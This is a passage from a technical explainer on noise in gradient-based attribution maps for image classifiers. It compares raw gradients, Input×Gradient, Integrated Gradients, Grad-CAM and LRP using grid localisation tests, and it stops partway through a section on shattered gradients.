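# Noise in gradient attribution maps, and what Gaussian smoothing does to it

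## Gradient attribution maps and what counts as noise in them

An attribution map is an image-sized array that gives each pixel a score for its effect on one output of an image classifier. People use these maps to check what a classifier responds to, such as whether the label "gazelle" depends on the animal or on the grass behind it. The maps that require the least computation use the gradient, which is the derivative of that output with respect to every pixel and takes one backward pass through the network. These maps often show high-scoring pixels scattered across the whole picture, where a person would expect a compact patch over the gazelle. This scatter is usually called noise. The term covers several different things, at least one of which may be a correct description of the classifier. Telling them apart requires some detail about what a classifier computes and what each kind of map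 extracts from it.

### From pixels to logits

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters a classifier as 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A convolutional network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides over the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. A layer has many filters, and each produces a new array with large values where the local pattern matches its weights. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a network with 64 filters in its first convolutional layer and 256 in each of the next four.

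A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows a convolution, replacing negative values with zero and leaving positive values unchanged. Without it, stacking convolutions would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Pooling layers then shrink the arrays by replacing groups of neighbouring values with their maximum or average. Finally, the network converts the remaining values into one number per class, called the logit. Some networks do this with fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position. Others score each position for each class and average the scores across positions.

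Attribution maps normally explain a class's logit rather than its probability, which the softmax computes from all the logits in a last step. A class's probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues give this reason for using the logit in a related technique, which searches for an image that maximises a class score.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can affect its value. For a 3×3 filter in the first layer, this is 3×3 pixels. A 3×3 filter in the second layer combines nine overlapping patches of that size, so it covers 5×5 pixels, and one in the third layer covers 7×7. Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster, because neighbouring positions after a pooling layer are further apart in the image. A logit combines all the remaining positions, so its receptive field is normally the entire image, and even a pixel in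 a corner of the sky can affect the score for "gazelle".

### Why the network is linear close to any one image

For a given image, every ReLU in the network is either on (its input is positive and passes through) or off (the output is zero). A convolution is a matrix multiplication, so a network with three layers of weights and no other constants is

$$f(x) = W_3\,S_2(x)\,W_2\,S_1(x)\,W_1\,x ,$$

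where $x$ is the image as a long column of numbers, the $W$ are the weights, and each $S(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) derives the key property from this form. Change the image so slightly that no ReLU switches, and the $S$ matrices stay as they were. The whole product in front of $x$ is then a fixed row of numbers, and the network is a plain weighted sum of pixels. Max-pooling fits the same picture, as long as the same position keeps winning the maximum.

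The images that share one on/off pattern form a region with flat sides. The network has a constant slope inside each region, as *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) sets out, and the slope generally changes across a boundary. The gradient therefore describes the network exactly within one region and carries no information about the next. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) finds that in a network at initialisation, before any training, the average distance to the nearest boundary scales like the inverse of the number of neurons, so ten times as many neurons put the boundary about ten times closer. This result gives no exact figure for a working classifier, which has been trained, but it does explain why "close to the image" has to mean very close.

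### Three maps from the same derivative

Let $f$ be the logit of the class to explain, and let $x_{i,c}$ be the value of pixel $i$ in colour channel $c$. The raw gradient is

$$g_{i,c}(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,c}} .$$

The gradient component $g_{i,c}$ measures how fast the logit changes as the value of pixel $i$ in color channel $c$ changes. This gives three numbers per pixel, but a map shows only one. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value, $\max_c |g_{i,c}|$, and most pictures of raw gradients still show some form of absolute value.

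Taking absolute values discards the sign, and there is a decent case for doing so. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one. Both are equally balls, so the sign there reflects lighting. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they got clearer maps from absolute values. On handwritten digits, which are always white on black in their dataset, a positive gradient does indicate support for the class. Absolute values make evidence for the class look the same as evidence against it, and they prevent neighbouring scores of opposite sign from cancelling when averaged.

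Input×Gradient, or IxG, keeps the sign and multiplies by the pixel value:

$$\mathrm{IxG}_i(x) = \sum_c x_{i,c}\; g_{i,c}(x) .$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. They sum over the colour channels, which can give a very different result from taking the maximum. Suppose a grey pixel has gradient 3 in red, −3 in green and 0 in blue. The maximum rule gives it a score of 3, but the IxG sum gives it zero because the red and green terms cancel. The zero reflects the fact that making the pixel brighter or darker would not change the logit, while the 3 reflects the logit's sensitivity to a shift in hue.

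Smilkov and colleagues also note that multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gives any pixel with value zero a score of zero, whatever its gradient. If zero encodes black, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted. Which pixels are affected depends on the encoding. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred around zero, so in their case pixels of average colour would get a score of zero.

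Integrated Gradients, or IG, addresses a different weakness. A gradient is local, and the logit can be flat at the image even though it rose a long way to get there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the function goes from 0 to 1, but it has been flat since $x=1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and both the raw gradient and IxG give the only input there is no credit at all. Their fix starts from a baseline $x'$, an image that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black one. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the difference between the two:

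$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \sum_c (x_{i,c}-x'_{i,c}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,c}}\, d\alpha .$$

In the one-variable case, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 in the input gives 1, the full change in the output. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points bring the result within about 5% of the integral.

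The scores added up to exactly 1 because IG satisfies completeness, which means that a map's scores add up to the change in the logit between baseline and input, $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$. The proof uses $h(\alpha) = f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$, the logit along the path. By the chain rule, the derivative of $h$ is the sum over all pixel values of the gradient times the difference between input and baseline. The integral of this derivative from 0 to 1 is the sum of the IG scores, and it equals $h(1)-h(0)$, the change in the logit. The kinks of the ReLUs don't affect the integral because they take up a negligible part of the path.

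Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how they are distributed. Adding 5 to the score of one background pixel and subtracting 5 from its neighbour's leaves the map complete but makes it look much worse. The attributions also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), IG assigns ½ to each feature. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Both results are complete relative to their baselines.

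### A two-pixel example

Take a "network" with two pixels $a$ and $b$, one ReLU and no bias:

$$f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b), \qquad a = 1,\; b = 0.5 .$$

The value inside the ReLU is 1.5, so the ReLU is on and the output is 1.5. The gradient is the pair of weights, (2, −1). Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives an IxG map of (2, −0.5), and the two scores sum to 1.5, the output. With absolute values, the map would be (2, 0.5), and its sum, 2.5, would not equal the output.

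IG from a zero baseline follows the path $(\alpha, 0.5\alpha)$, where the value inside the ReLU is $2\alpha - 0.5\alpha = 1.5\alpha$. This is positive everywhere except at the start, so the gradient is (2, −1) along the rest of the path, and its average is also (2, −1). Multiplying that average by the pixel values gives (2, −0.5) again.

The agreement also holds for inputs with many more than two pixels. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that IG from a zero baseline equals IxG for any network in which scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. ReLU networks with ordinary pooling have this property if they have no bias terms, the constants that most networks add to each weighted sum. Dimming an image towards black then shrinks every value in the network in proportion. No value changes sign, so no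 ReLU switches and the whole path lies in one linear region. IxG therefore satisfies completeness for all of these networks. Sarpong and Commey write that IxG satisfies completeness only when $f$ is linear, which is too narrow. ReLU(2a − b) is not linear, but its IxG scores still sum to its output.

### Speckle, outside score and instability

Complaints about noisy maps run together three properties that have separate definitions and separate causes.

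Speckle is rapid variation between neighbouring pixels. One pixel on the gazelle's flank scores high, the next near zero or strongly negative, and the one after that high again. In signal processing terms, the map has a lot of energy at high frequencies. You can measure speckle from a single map without knowing where the gazelle is.

Outside score is attribution on pixels outside the object. Measuring it requires an outline of the object, a box around it, or some substitute.

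Instability is a change in the map when the input changes by an amount too small to see, so detecting it requires at least two maps. Sarpong and Commey list two formal definitions of stability. The weaker, continuity, requires that the map not jump as the image varies. The stronger, Lipschitz stability, requires a fixed constant $L$ such that two maps never differ by more than $L$ times the difference between their images. Raw gradients fail both in practice, which is one of the main motivations for SmoothGrad, a method that averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

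Even the two-pixel network can produce unstable maps. At $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.99$, the output is 0.01 and the IxG map is (1, −0.99). Raising $b$ to 1.01 switches off the ReLU. The output falls by only 0.01, to zero, but the map changes to (0, 0). IG from a zero baseline gives the same maps here, so averaging gradients along a path does not by itself guarantee a stable map.

A map can have any one of these properties without the others. Simonyan and colleagues introduce their method with a linear classifier, whose logit is a weighted sum of pixels, $w^{T}x + b$. Its raw gradient is $w$ for every image. If the weights vary wildly from pixel to pixel, the map is all speckle, yet it is perfectly stable and describes the model exactly. A map with an even, smooth patch of score over the grass has outside score but no speckle. If the smooth patch falls on the gazelle's head for one photograph and on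 its hind legs for an indistinguishable copy, the map is unstable, though each version would look excellent on its own. The distinction matters for any remedy, because averaging neighbouring scores reduces speckle by construction but barely changes a broad smooth patch on the wrong part of the picture.

### When score outside the object is correct

Outside score is the hardest of the three to call an error. A classifier trains on labels, and nothing in the labels restricts it to using the object. If most butterflies of some species sit on leaves in the training photographs, leaf texture is useful evidence and the network will probably learn to use it. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly for which IG also highlights the leaf, and they treat the leaf as a plausible contributor to the prediction. If the leaf did contribute, a test that lowered the map's score for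 highlighting it would penalise an accurate map. They also say they could not think of an empirical test that distinguishes faults in the model from faults in the attribution method.

Smilkov and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that the scattered pixels really are central to the decision. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tried to refute this. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a 10×10 patch of random values, and trained a convolutional network on these images. The patch carries no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed. Yet the raw gradient on the patch was consistently nonzero across the test images. They considered only the 8×8 area furthest into the corner, because a 3×3 filter at the edge of the patch also covers ordinary pixels.

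This experiment shows that a high score in a raw gradient map is poor evidence that the pixel helps the network classify. It does not show that gradient maps can be untruthful, as Kim and colleagues conclude. The random patch is useless for telling classes apart, but the logit may still depend on it, because the network runs the same filters over that corner as over the rest of the image, and nothing in training requires their responses there to cancel exactly. If the logit does shift a little when the random values change, a nonzero gradient is correct, even though that sensitivity doesn't help classification. Kim and colleagues also caution that not all noise need come from irrelevant features.

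Their second experiment tested more directly how much the background matters. On 100 correctly classified images, they switched off activations inside the network, either on the object or on the background, and measured how far the correct logit exceeded the highest of the other nine. This margin fell more when they switched off object activations. The background therefore matters less than the object, but the result does not show that it is irrelevant. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the attribution method.

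The object's outline is a doubtful standard for identifying noise, because a network may also use the context around the object. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) avoid this problem by using a grid of images from different classes. When they computed gradient maps at the pixels, they found that positive score was nearly as likely to fall outside the image of the class being explained as inside it.

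The comparison map is Grad-CAM, which normally takes the arrays of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average of the logit's gradient over it, and adds the results. The map is coarse because it has only one score per position in that layer, and it explains only the short part of the network between that layer and the logit.

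## Where the scores fall at the input, middle and final layers

A gradient map at the pixels and a Grad-CAM map differ both in the method that produces the scores and in the part of the network that the scores explain. When the gradient map looks worse, either difference could be the reason. Rao and colleagues separated the two by computing each method at several depths of the same network. They began with VGG11 and ResNet18. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) added VGG19, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet, all convolutional networks. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from the depth at which it is computed.

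### A grid with a known right cell

Besides the problem of context, tests that use a box around the object are limited by the size of the box, which often fills most of the picture. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight networks, counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel lands in such a box. On its images, a point chosen at random would hit 61% of the time, so a perfect map would beat guessing by only 39 percentage points.

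The Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, replaces the box with a cell in a grid. The test joins four photographs from different classes into a 2×2 square of 448×448 pixels, runs the network on the whole square and computes one map for each class. For the "gazelle" logit, the correct region is the entire gazelle photograph, including the grass, so the test doesn't penalise a map for showing that the network uses the grass.

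Rao and colleagues used only photographs from the ImageNet validation set that the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.99 when given each one alone. They reasoned that a photograph the network confidently classifies as a bus should contain little evidence for "gazelle". They built 500 grids for each network, which gave 2,000 maps per method.

These networks normally take images of 224×224 pixels. On the larger square, the convolutional layers produce larger arrays, and the classifier scores every position in them and averages the results into one logit per class, so every cell can affect every logit. The fully connected layers of a VGG network cover 7×7 positions at a time, so on a 2×2 grid they slide over 64 overlapping windows, some of which include parts of two or more photographs.

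The localisation score is the share of all positive attribution that lies in the right cell. Sum each pixel's score over the colour channels, then add up the pixel scores in each cell, counting negative ones as zero. Call the four totals $P_1$ to $P_4$. For the class in cell $i$, the localisation score is

$$L_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + P_3 + P_4} .$$

A map scores 1 if all its positive attribution is in the correct cell, and 0 if it has no positive attribution anywhere. A map with evenly spread attribution scores 0.25 on a 2×2 grid and 0.11 on the 3×3 grids that Rao and colleagues built from CIFAR-10. They take the absolute values of raw gradients before scoring, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient counts as positive.

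The formula sets any negative pixel score to zero before adding the scores up. A cell with +10 on one pixel and −10 on its neighbour therefore adds 10 to the denominator, although the two scores cancel. A method that produces large scores of both signs will do badly on this measure even if its sums over the cells are correct.

### Treating the early layers as preprocessing

Any of these methods can explain part of a network instead of all of it. Split the network into two functions,

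$$f_{\text{full}} = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}} ,$$

where $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains the layers up to the chosen depth and $f_{\text{explain}}$ contains the rest. Run the image through $f_{\text{pre}}$ once, and treat the resulting arrays as if they were the input image. IxG then multiplies each value in those arrays by the gradient of the logit with respect to that value, and adds up the products over the channels at each position. IG follows a path from a baseline array to the actual one.

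At the input layer, $f_{\text{pre}}$ leaves the input unchanged, so the map covers the whole network. The middle layer is the ninth of 16 convolutional layers in VGG19 and the fifth of eight in VGG11. The final layer is the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM is usually applied.

Deeper maps are also smaller. For a 448×448 grid, the last convolutional layer has 28×28 positions in a VGG network and 14×14 in a ResNet. Rao and colleagues enlarge these maps to 448×448 by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between positions with weighted averages of their scores. This spreads some of the score across cell borders, so a deep map may fall slightly short of a perfect localisation score for this reason alone.

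### Localisation improves with depth

At the input, raw gradients, IxG and IG all localise poorly on the grids. Positive score is nearly as likely to fall on a given pixel outside the correct cell as on one inside it. Since the other three cells together cover three times the area, most of the positive score lands in the wrong photographs, and the localisation score is not far above 0.25.

IxG and IG improve steadily from the input to the final layer, where they localise about as well as Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues find this trend in all seven networks when they plot the average localisation score against depth. Grad-CAM scores poorly at nearly every depth and improves only close to the final layer. At the input of VGG19, its median score is below that of an even map, and its maps mark edges in all four photographs, whatever the class. The usual comparison therefore evaluates Grad-CAM at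 the final layer, its best depth, and IxG at the input, its worst.

The agreement at the final layer is less surprising on some networks than on others. In all but the two VGG networks, the final convolutional layer leads straight into an average over positions and then a single layer of class weights. Write $a_{k,p}$ for the value of channel $k$ at position $p$, $N$ for the number of positions, $w_k$ for the class's weight on channel $k$ and $b$ for its bias. The logit is

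$$f = b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \sum_k w_k\, a_{k,p} ,$$

and its gradient with respect to $a_{k,p}$ is $w_k/N$ at every position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions before multiplying, but here the average equals each individual value. IxG and Grad-CAM both give position $p$ the score $\sum_k w_k a_{k,p}/N$, and so does IG from a zero baseline, because the gradient is constant along its path. (Grad-CAM usually discards negative scores afterwards, which the localisation formula does anyway.) On these five networks the match is a matter of algebra.

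VGG11 and VGG19 have a max-pooling layer and three fully connected layers with ReLUs between the last convolutional layer and the logit, so the gradient at that convolutional layer differs from one position to the next. This makes them a stricter test for IxG and IG, which still localise about as well as Grad-CAM at that layer.

The same formula explains the raw gradient's score. At the final layer of a ResNet, the gradient is $w_k/N$ everywhere, so its map is flat and scores exactly 0.25. All the information about location comes from the activations, which are the input at this layer. Multiplying by the input therefore makes IxG useful here, although it looks like a minor variation at the pixels.

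Averages over 2,000 maps could hide differences between methods on individual grids, so Rao and colleagues also compared how the methods rank the same grids from best to worst localised. The Spearman rank correlation between IG at the input and Grad-CAM at the final layer is 0.30 on VGG19 and 0.16 on ResNet152, where 1 would mean an identical order. For IxG at the input, the correlations with Grad-CAM are 0.20 and 0.10. When all methods operate at the final layer of VGG19, the correlations between them are moderate to strong. So IG and IxG lose most of the information about which grids have clearly located evidence when they are applied at the input.

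Part of the gain with depth might come just from having fewer, larger units to score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) provides a check, though it uses object outlines instead of grids. It averages every map over the same 16×16-pixel cells before finding the maximum, and the leading methods then score closer together. The size of the scored units therefore matters in its own right. A single position at the final layer already combines evidence from many pixels, while a map at the input divides that evidence among them.

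### Cells that cannot affect the logit

In GridPG, score in a wrong cell may not be an error, because the photograph there can change the logit. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second test, DiFull, that removes this influence. They pass each of the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately, which has the same effect as setting a filter's weights to zero wherever it would overlap a neighbouring cell. Each cell then gets its own copy of the classifier, connected only to that cell's arrays. Changing a pixel outside the right cell cannot change the logit, so any score on such a pixel is an error.

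DiFull removes the connections rather than blanking out part of the image, because a black square still enters the network as pixel values, and its shape and position can affect the output.

The top-left and bottom-right photographs in each grid show the same class, and Rao and colleagues compute maps only for those two cells. Only one of the two photographs affects the logit, so a method that highlights everything resembling the class will wrongly mark both. The test uses 1,000 such grids, which give 2,000 maps per method.

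Raw gradients, IxG and IG localise almost perfectly on DiFull at every depth, and they make no errors at the input. Their small losses deeper in the network come from enlarging the maps. Grad-CAM does worse on DiFull than on GridPG because it averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid and applies the average everywhere, so the bottom-right cell can receive attribution even though its gradient is zero. RISE covers the image with random masks and credits the pixels that stay visible when the class score is high, so it also gives attribution to pixels in disconnected cells that happen to be visible along with the right cell. Occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time and records the change in the output, is nearly perfect at the input.

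This result was certain in advance for gradient methods. If changing a pixel never changes the logit, the derivative with respect to that pixel is zero at every image, including those along IG's path. Multiplying by the pixel value or averaging along the path still gives zero. The experiment confirms that the code works and shows that other popular methods fail, but its 2,000 maps were not needed to establish the result for IxG.

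Since these methods give no score to pixels without influence, a nonzero score in a wrong GridPG cell means that the logit's slope with respect to that pixel's value is nonzero. This doesn't necessarily make the pixel evidence for the class, because its influence may be tiny or cancelled by an equal and opposite influence next to it.

DiPart is less artificial because the network processes the grid as a whole, although each cell keeps its own classifier. Information can cross the border between cells, but only as far as the receptive fields at the edge of a cell reach. IxG and IG localise a little less well towards the input, and their maps show a narrow band of score just beyond the border of the right cell, but the scores no longer scatter over entire wrong photographs. The scatter on GridPG therefore depends on the last step, where the classifier combines all grid positions into a single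 logit.

### Mixed signs on the way back to the pixels

IxG satisfies completeness for ReLU networks without biases, and the layers above any point in such a network also form a ReLU network without biases. The scores therefore add up to the logit at every depth, so the input map and the final-layer map for the same logit have the same total.

However, the positive and negative parts of that total can grow a great deal. Suppose a final-layer map has a total of +4 in the right cell and −1 in each of the other three, which adds up to a logit of 1. Each cell contains only one sign, so the localisation score is a perfect 1. Now suppose that, at the input, the right cell's +4 has become +14 and −10, spread over many pixels, and each −1 has become +9 and −10. Every cell's total is unchanged, but the localisation score has dropped to 14/(14+27), or 0.34.

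Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes it possible to test whether this happens in real networks. LRP starts from the logit and moves backwards through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed into it. The rule for that division is adjustable. In the version with a parameter $\gamma$, a unit $j$ with activation $a_j \ge 0$ and weights $w_{jk}$ to the units $k$ above it gets

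$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma\, w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma\, w_{j'k}^{+})}\; R_k ,$$

where $w^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. At $\gamma = 0$, positive and negative contributions count equally, and the result is close to IxG. As $\gamma$ grows, positive contributions count for more. In the limit they are the only ones that count, which is known as the $z^+$ rule.

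Suppose a unit has a score of 1 and two inputs that contribute +3 and −2. At $\gamma = 0$ the inputs get scores of 3 and −2, which add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 5. If the rule divides each of these scores in the same proportions at the next layer down, the absolute values there add up to 25, unless some of the scores reach the same unit and cancel. At $\gamma = 0.25$ the two inputs get scores of 2.14 and −1.14, and the absolute values add up to 3.29. Under the $z^+$ rule the scores are 1 and 0, so the sum of absolute values doesn't grow, however many layers follow.

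Rao and colleagues ran this comparison for LRP on VGG19 and ResNet152, with $\gamma$ at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, and with the $z^+$ rule. With $\gamma$ at 0.01 or below, LRP localises poorly on GridPG, especially at the input. With $\gamma$ at 0.1 or 0.25, or with the $z^+$ rule, it localises well at all three depths on both networks, better than any other method they tested. For each network, the grids and the logit stay the same and only the weight of negative contributions in the convolutional layers changes, so the mixture of signs in the backward pass is a strong candidate for the cause of the scatter.

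These results are not a reason to prefer LRP as a description of the network. If an LRP rule passes on only positive contributions, a positive score at the final layer stays positive all the way to the pixels. The input map then mostly reproduces the final-layer map in finer detail, as Rao and colleagues point out, and it omits the negative contributions that the network computes in between. The localisation score doesn't reflect this omission because it counts only positive attribution.

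### Score on disconnected pixels in an equivalent network

The LRP rule that localises so well can also give a score to cells that have no influence on the output, whereas the gradient for such cells is zero by definition. On an ordinary DiFull network, LRP gives the disconnected cells no score. Rao and colleagues altered the network without changing what it computes, by inserting a layer just before the classifier. This layer passes on the connected cell's signals unchanged and has two extra units. One sums all the activations from the disconnected cells, and the other computes the negative of that sum. The next layer gives both units equal weight, so they cancel for every image.

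Suppose the right cell contributes 2 to a unit in the classifier, and the two extra units contribute +98 and −98. The unit's value is still 2. The $z^+$ rule leaves out the −98 and divides the score in proportion to 2 and 98, so the disconnected cells get 98% of it. The gradient with respect to any disconnected activation is still zero, because its two routes to the logit have opposite slopes, and IxG gives the same map as before. Altering VGG19 this way moved nearly all of LRP's score into cells that cannot affect the logit.

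Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs get identical maps. Rao and colleagues designed their pair of units to cancel exactly, and there is no evidence that training produces anything so extreme, but milder cases are common. For example, a program can merge a normalisation layer into its neighbour or keep it separate, and LRP may distribute the score differently in each case even though the output is the same.

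### What the grid leaves open

The assumption behind GridPG fails when two photographs share features. Rao and colleagues show a grid with dogs of two breeds in opposite corners. The network classifies each dog correctly on its own, but when Occlusion explains the first dog's logit in the grid, it also assigns score to the second dog. Occlusion measures changes in the output, so the second dog does raise the first dog's logit. The second dog's score disappears when the cells are disconnected. GridPG therefore penalizes a map that marks both dogs, even though the map describes the network correctly.

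Such cases also appear among the worst results of otherwise good methods. Rao and colleagues sorted all maps by localisation score, and in the bottom few per cent, IxG and Grad-CAM at the final layer often marked class-consistent features in other photographs. The network may well have used those features, so even at the final layer a score below 1 isn't necessarily a fault of the method.

Neither test checks where the scores fall within the right cell. A map that put its entire score on one arbitrary pixel of the gazelle photograph would get a perfect result on both GridPG and DiFull. Rao and colleagues therefore describe DiFull as a coarse check that every faithful method should pass, but passing it does not show that a method is good. The grids also contain only photographs that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence, so they don't test maps for doubtful or wrong classifications,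 where an explanation may be most useful.

### The training of the classifier changes the score

A further complication comes from the logit itself. Networks usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the logits only through the softmax, and adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, work out the consequence for a linear classifier on top of a fixed network. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the network's final features and $\mathbf{w}_c$ the weights of class $c$. Add one vector $\Delta\mathbf{w}$ to the weights of all classes, and each logit changes by the same amount:

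$$(\mathbf{w}_c + \Delta\mathbf{w})^{T}\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{w}_c^{T}\mathbf{a} + \Delta\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{a} .$$

The predicted probabilities and the loss are the same for both classifiers, but the attribution maps differ. With IxG, every class's map gains the same addition, the attribution map of $\Delta\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{a}$. If that addition is large and positive, the four maps for a grid become nearly identical. A single map's shares in the four cells add up to 1, so the average localisation score tends to 0.25 regardless of what the photographs show.

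Gairola and colleagues constructed two such classifiers and used LRP to explain the same class in both. One got a GridPG score of 65.7% and the other 11.9%, less than half of what a map with evenly spread attribution would get. Each map could still be right about its own logit, because the two logits are different functions of the image. The problem is asking which pixels raise a logit when its zero point is arbitrary. Explaining the difference between two logits would remove the addition they share, but the explanation would hold only relative to the other class.

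They propose training the classifier with binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. Raising all logits together then incurs a penalty, because the answer for most classes should be no. They froze several ResNet-50 models pretrained by different methods and trained only a new linear classifier on each, once with each loss. With LRP, switching to binary cross-entropy raised the GridPG score from 52% to 92% for DINO and from 50% to 80% for MoCo v2, both of which learn without labels. For CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, the score rose from 19% to 51%.

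IG also localised better with the new classifiers, but IxG showed no consistent gain on conventional networks, which Gairola and colleagues attribute to those networks' erratic gradients. This explanation fits the results by depth, because a better classifier at the top of the network can do little about the scatter in an IxG map if that scatter arises mostly between the final layer and the pixels.

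The localisation scores that Gairola and colleagues report are harder to reconcile with the earlier grid tests, in which Rao and colleagues found that IG localised poorly at the input. With a linear classifier, IG scored between 69% and 83% on three versions of ResNet-50 trained without labels. The two studies used different networks and classifiers, so comparing results within each study is safer than comparing across them. In the individual photographs that Gairola and colleagues show, IG's attributions are still scattered across the whole image.

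### Grid tests on vision transformers

Rao and colleagues left the study of vision transformers to later work. A transformer cuts the image into square patches, often of 16×16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its layers repeatedly mix these lists, using attention weights that the network computes for each image. Any patch can exchange information with any other from the first layer on, so a transformer has no equivalent of the slowly growing receptive field in a convolutional network.

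*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) ran GridPG on four transformers, using 500 grids of confidently classified photographs and the same scoring formula. All maps are at the input's resolution. Scores are percentages, and a map with attribution spread evenly would score 25.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 | DINO ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IxG | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
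| IG | 39.9 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

IxG scores only five to eight points above a map that spreads its score evenly, similar to its results on the convolutional networks. The two LRP variants designed for transformers do far better, except for AttnLRP on the DINO network. On single photographs with a box around the object, IxG puts 55% to 70% of its positive score inside the box, so without the grid its maps would look fairly well localised.

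The gradient of a transformer also has a component that the gradient of a ReLU network lacks. Wróbel and colleagues write each layer as $F(X) = L(X)\,X$ plus a constant, where the matrix or set of factors $L(X)$ depends on the input. By the product rule, the layer's gradient is the sum of $L(X)$, which the layer applies to this input, and a second term for how $L$ changes with the input. In a ReLU layer, $L$ consists of fixed weights and on/off switches, so the second term is zero away from the kinks. Attention weights and the smooth activation functions that transformers use in place of ReLUs vary continuously with the image, so the second term is present at every layer, and IxG includes it.

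DAVE, the method Wróbel and colleagues propose, omits this term and averages over 50 copies of the image with small rotations, shifts, random flips and added noise. The scores in the table are for the finished maps, so they don't separate the effects of the two steps. Both steps move the result further from the derivative of the logit at the original image.

The same study includes two B-cos transformers, whose layers are designed so that training tends to align their weights with the inputs. Plain IxG scores about 55% on both, compared with 30% to 33% on the four conventional transformers. The formula for the map is the same, so the scatter depends heavily on how the network was built and trained. Gairola and colleagues found a similar dependence for methods specific to transformers. On a frozen ViT-B/16 trained with labels, switching the classifier to binary cross-entropy raised the GridPG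 score of one attention-based method from 34% to 50%, while the network's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.8%.

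## Gradients that change abruptly between nearly identical images

A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear region and changes at the boundary. If the boundaries are close together and the gradients on either side differ greatly, two photographs that look the same can produce very different maps. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured how similar gradients are at neighbouring inputs, and found that in deep networks without shortcuts between layers, the gradients resemble random noise. They were studying training, which works badly when the gradient changes completely over a small step, so using their finding to explain speckled attribution maps requires a further inference.

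### A network with a single input

Balduzzi and colleagues first built networks that take one number and return one number, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart. If every unit were linear, the derivative would be the same at all 256 inputs.

With one hidden layer, the derivative goes up and down, but neighbouring values stay close. Each ReLU switches on when the input passes that unit's threshold, and the derivative is the sum of the weights of the units that are on. Moving along the line therefore adds one random weight at a time, which makes the derivative a random walk. With 24 layers, the derivative at one point is almost unrelated to the derivative at the next, and the plot looks like white noise. The result for a 50-layer residual network, where each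 layer's output is added to its input so that a signal can also bypass the layer, fell in between.

### Fewer shared paths with every layer

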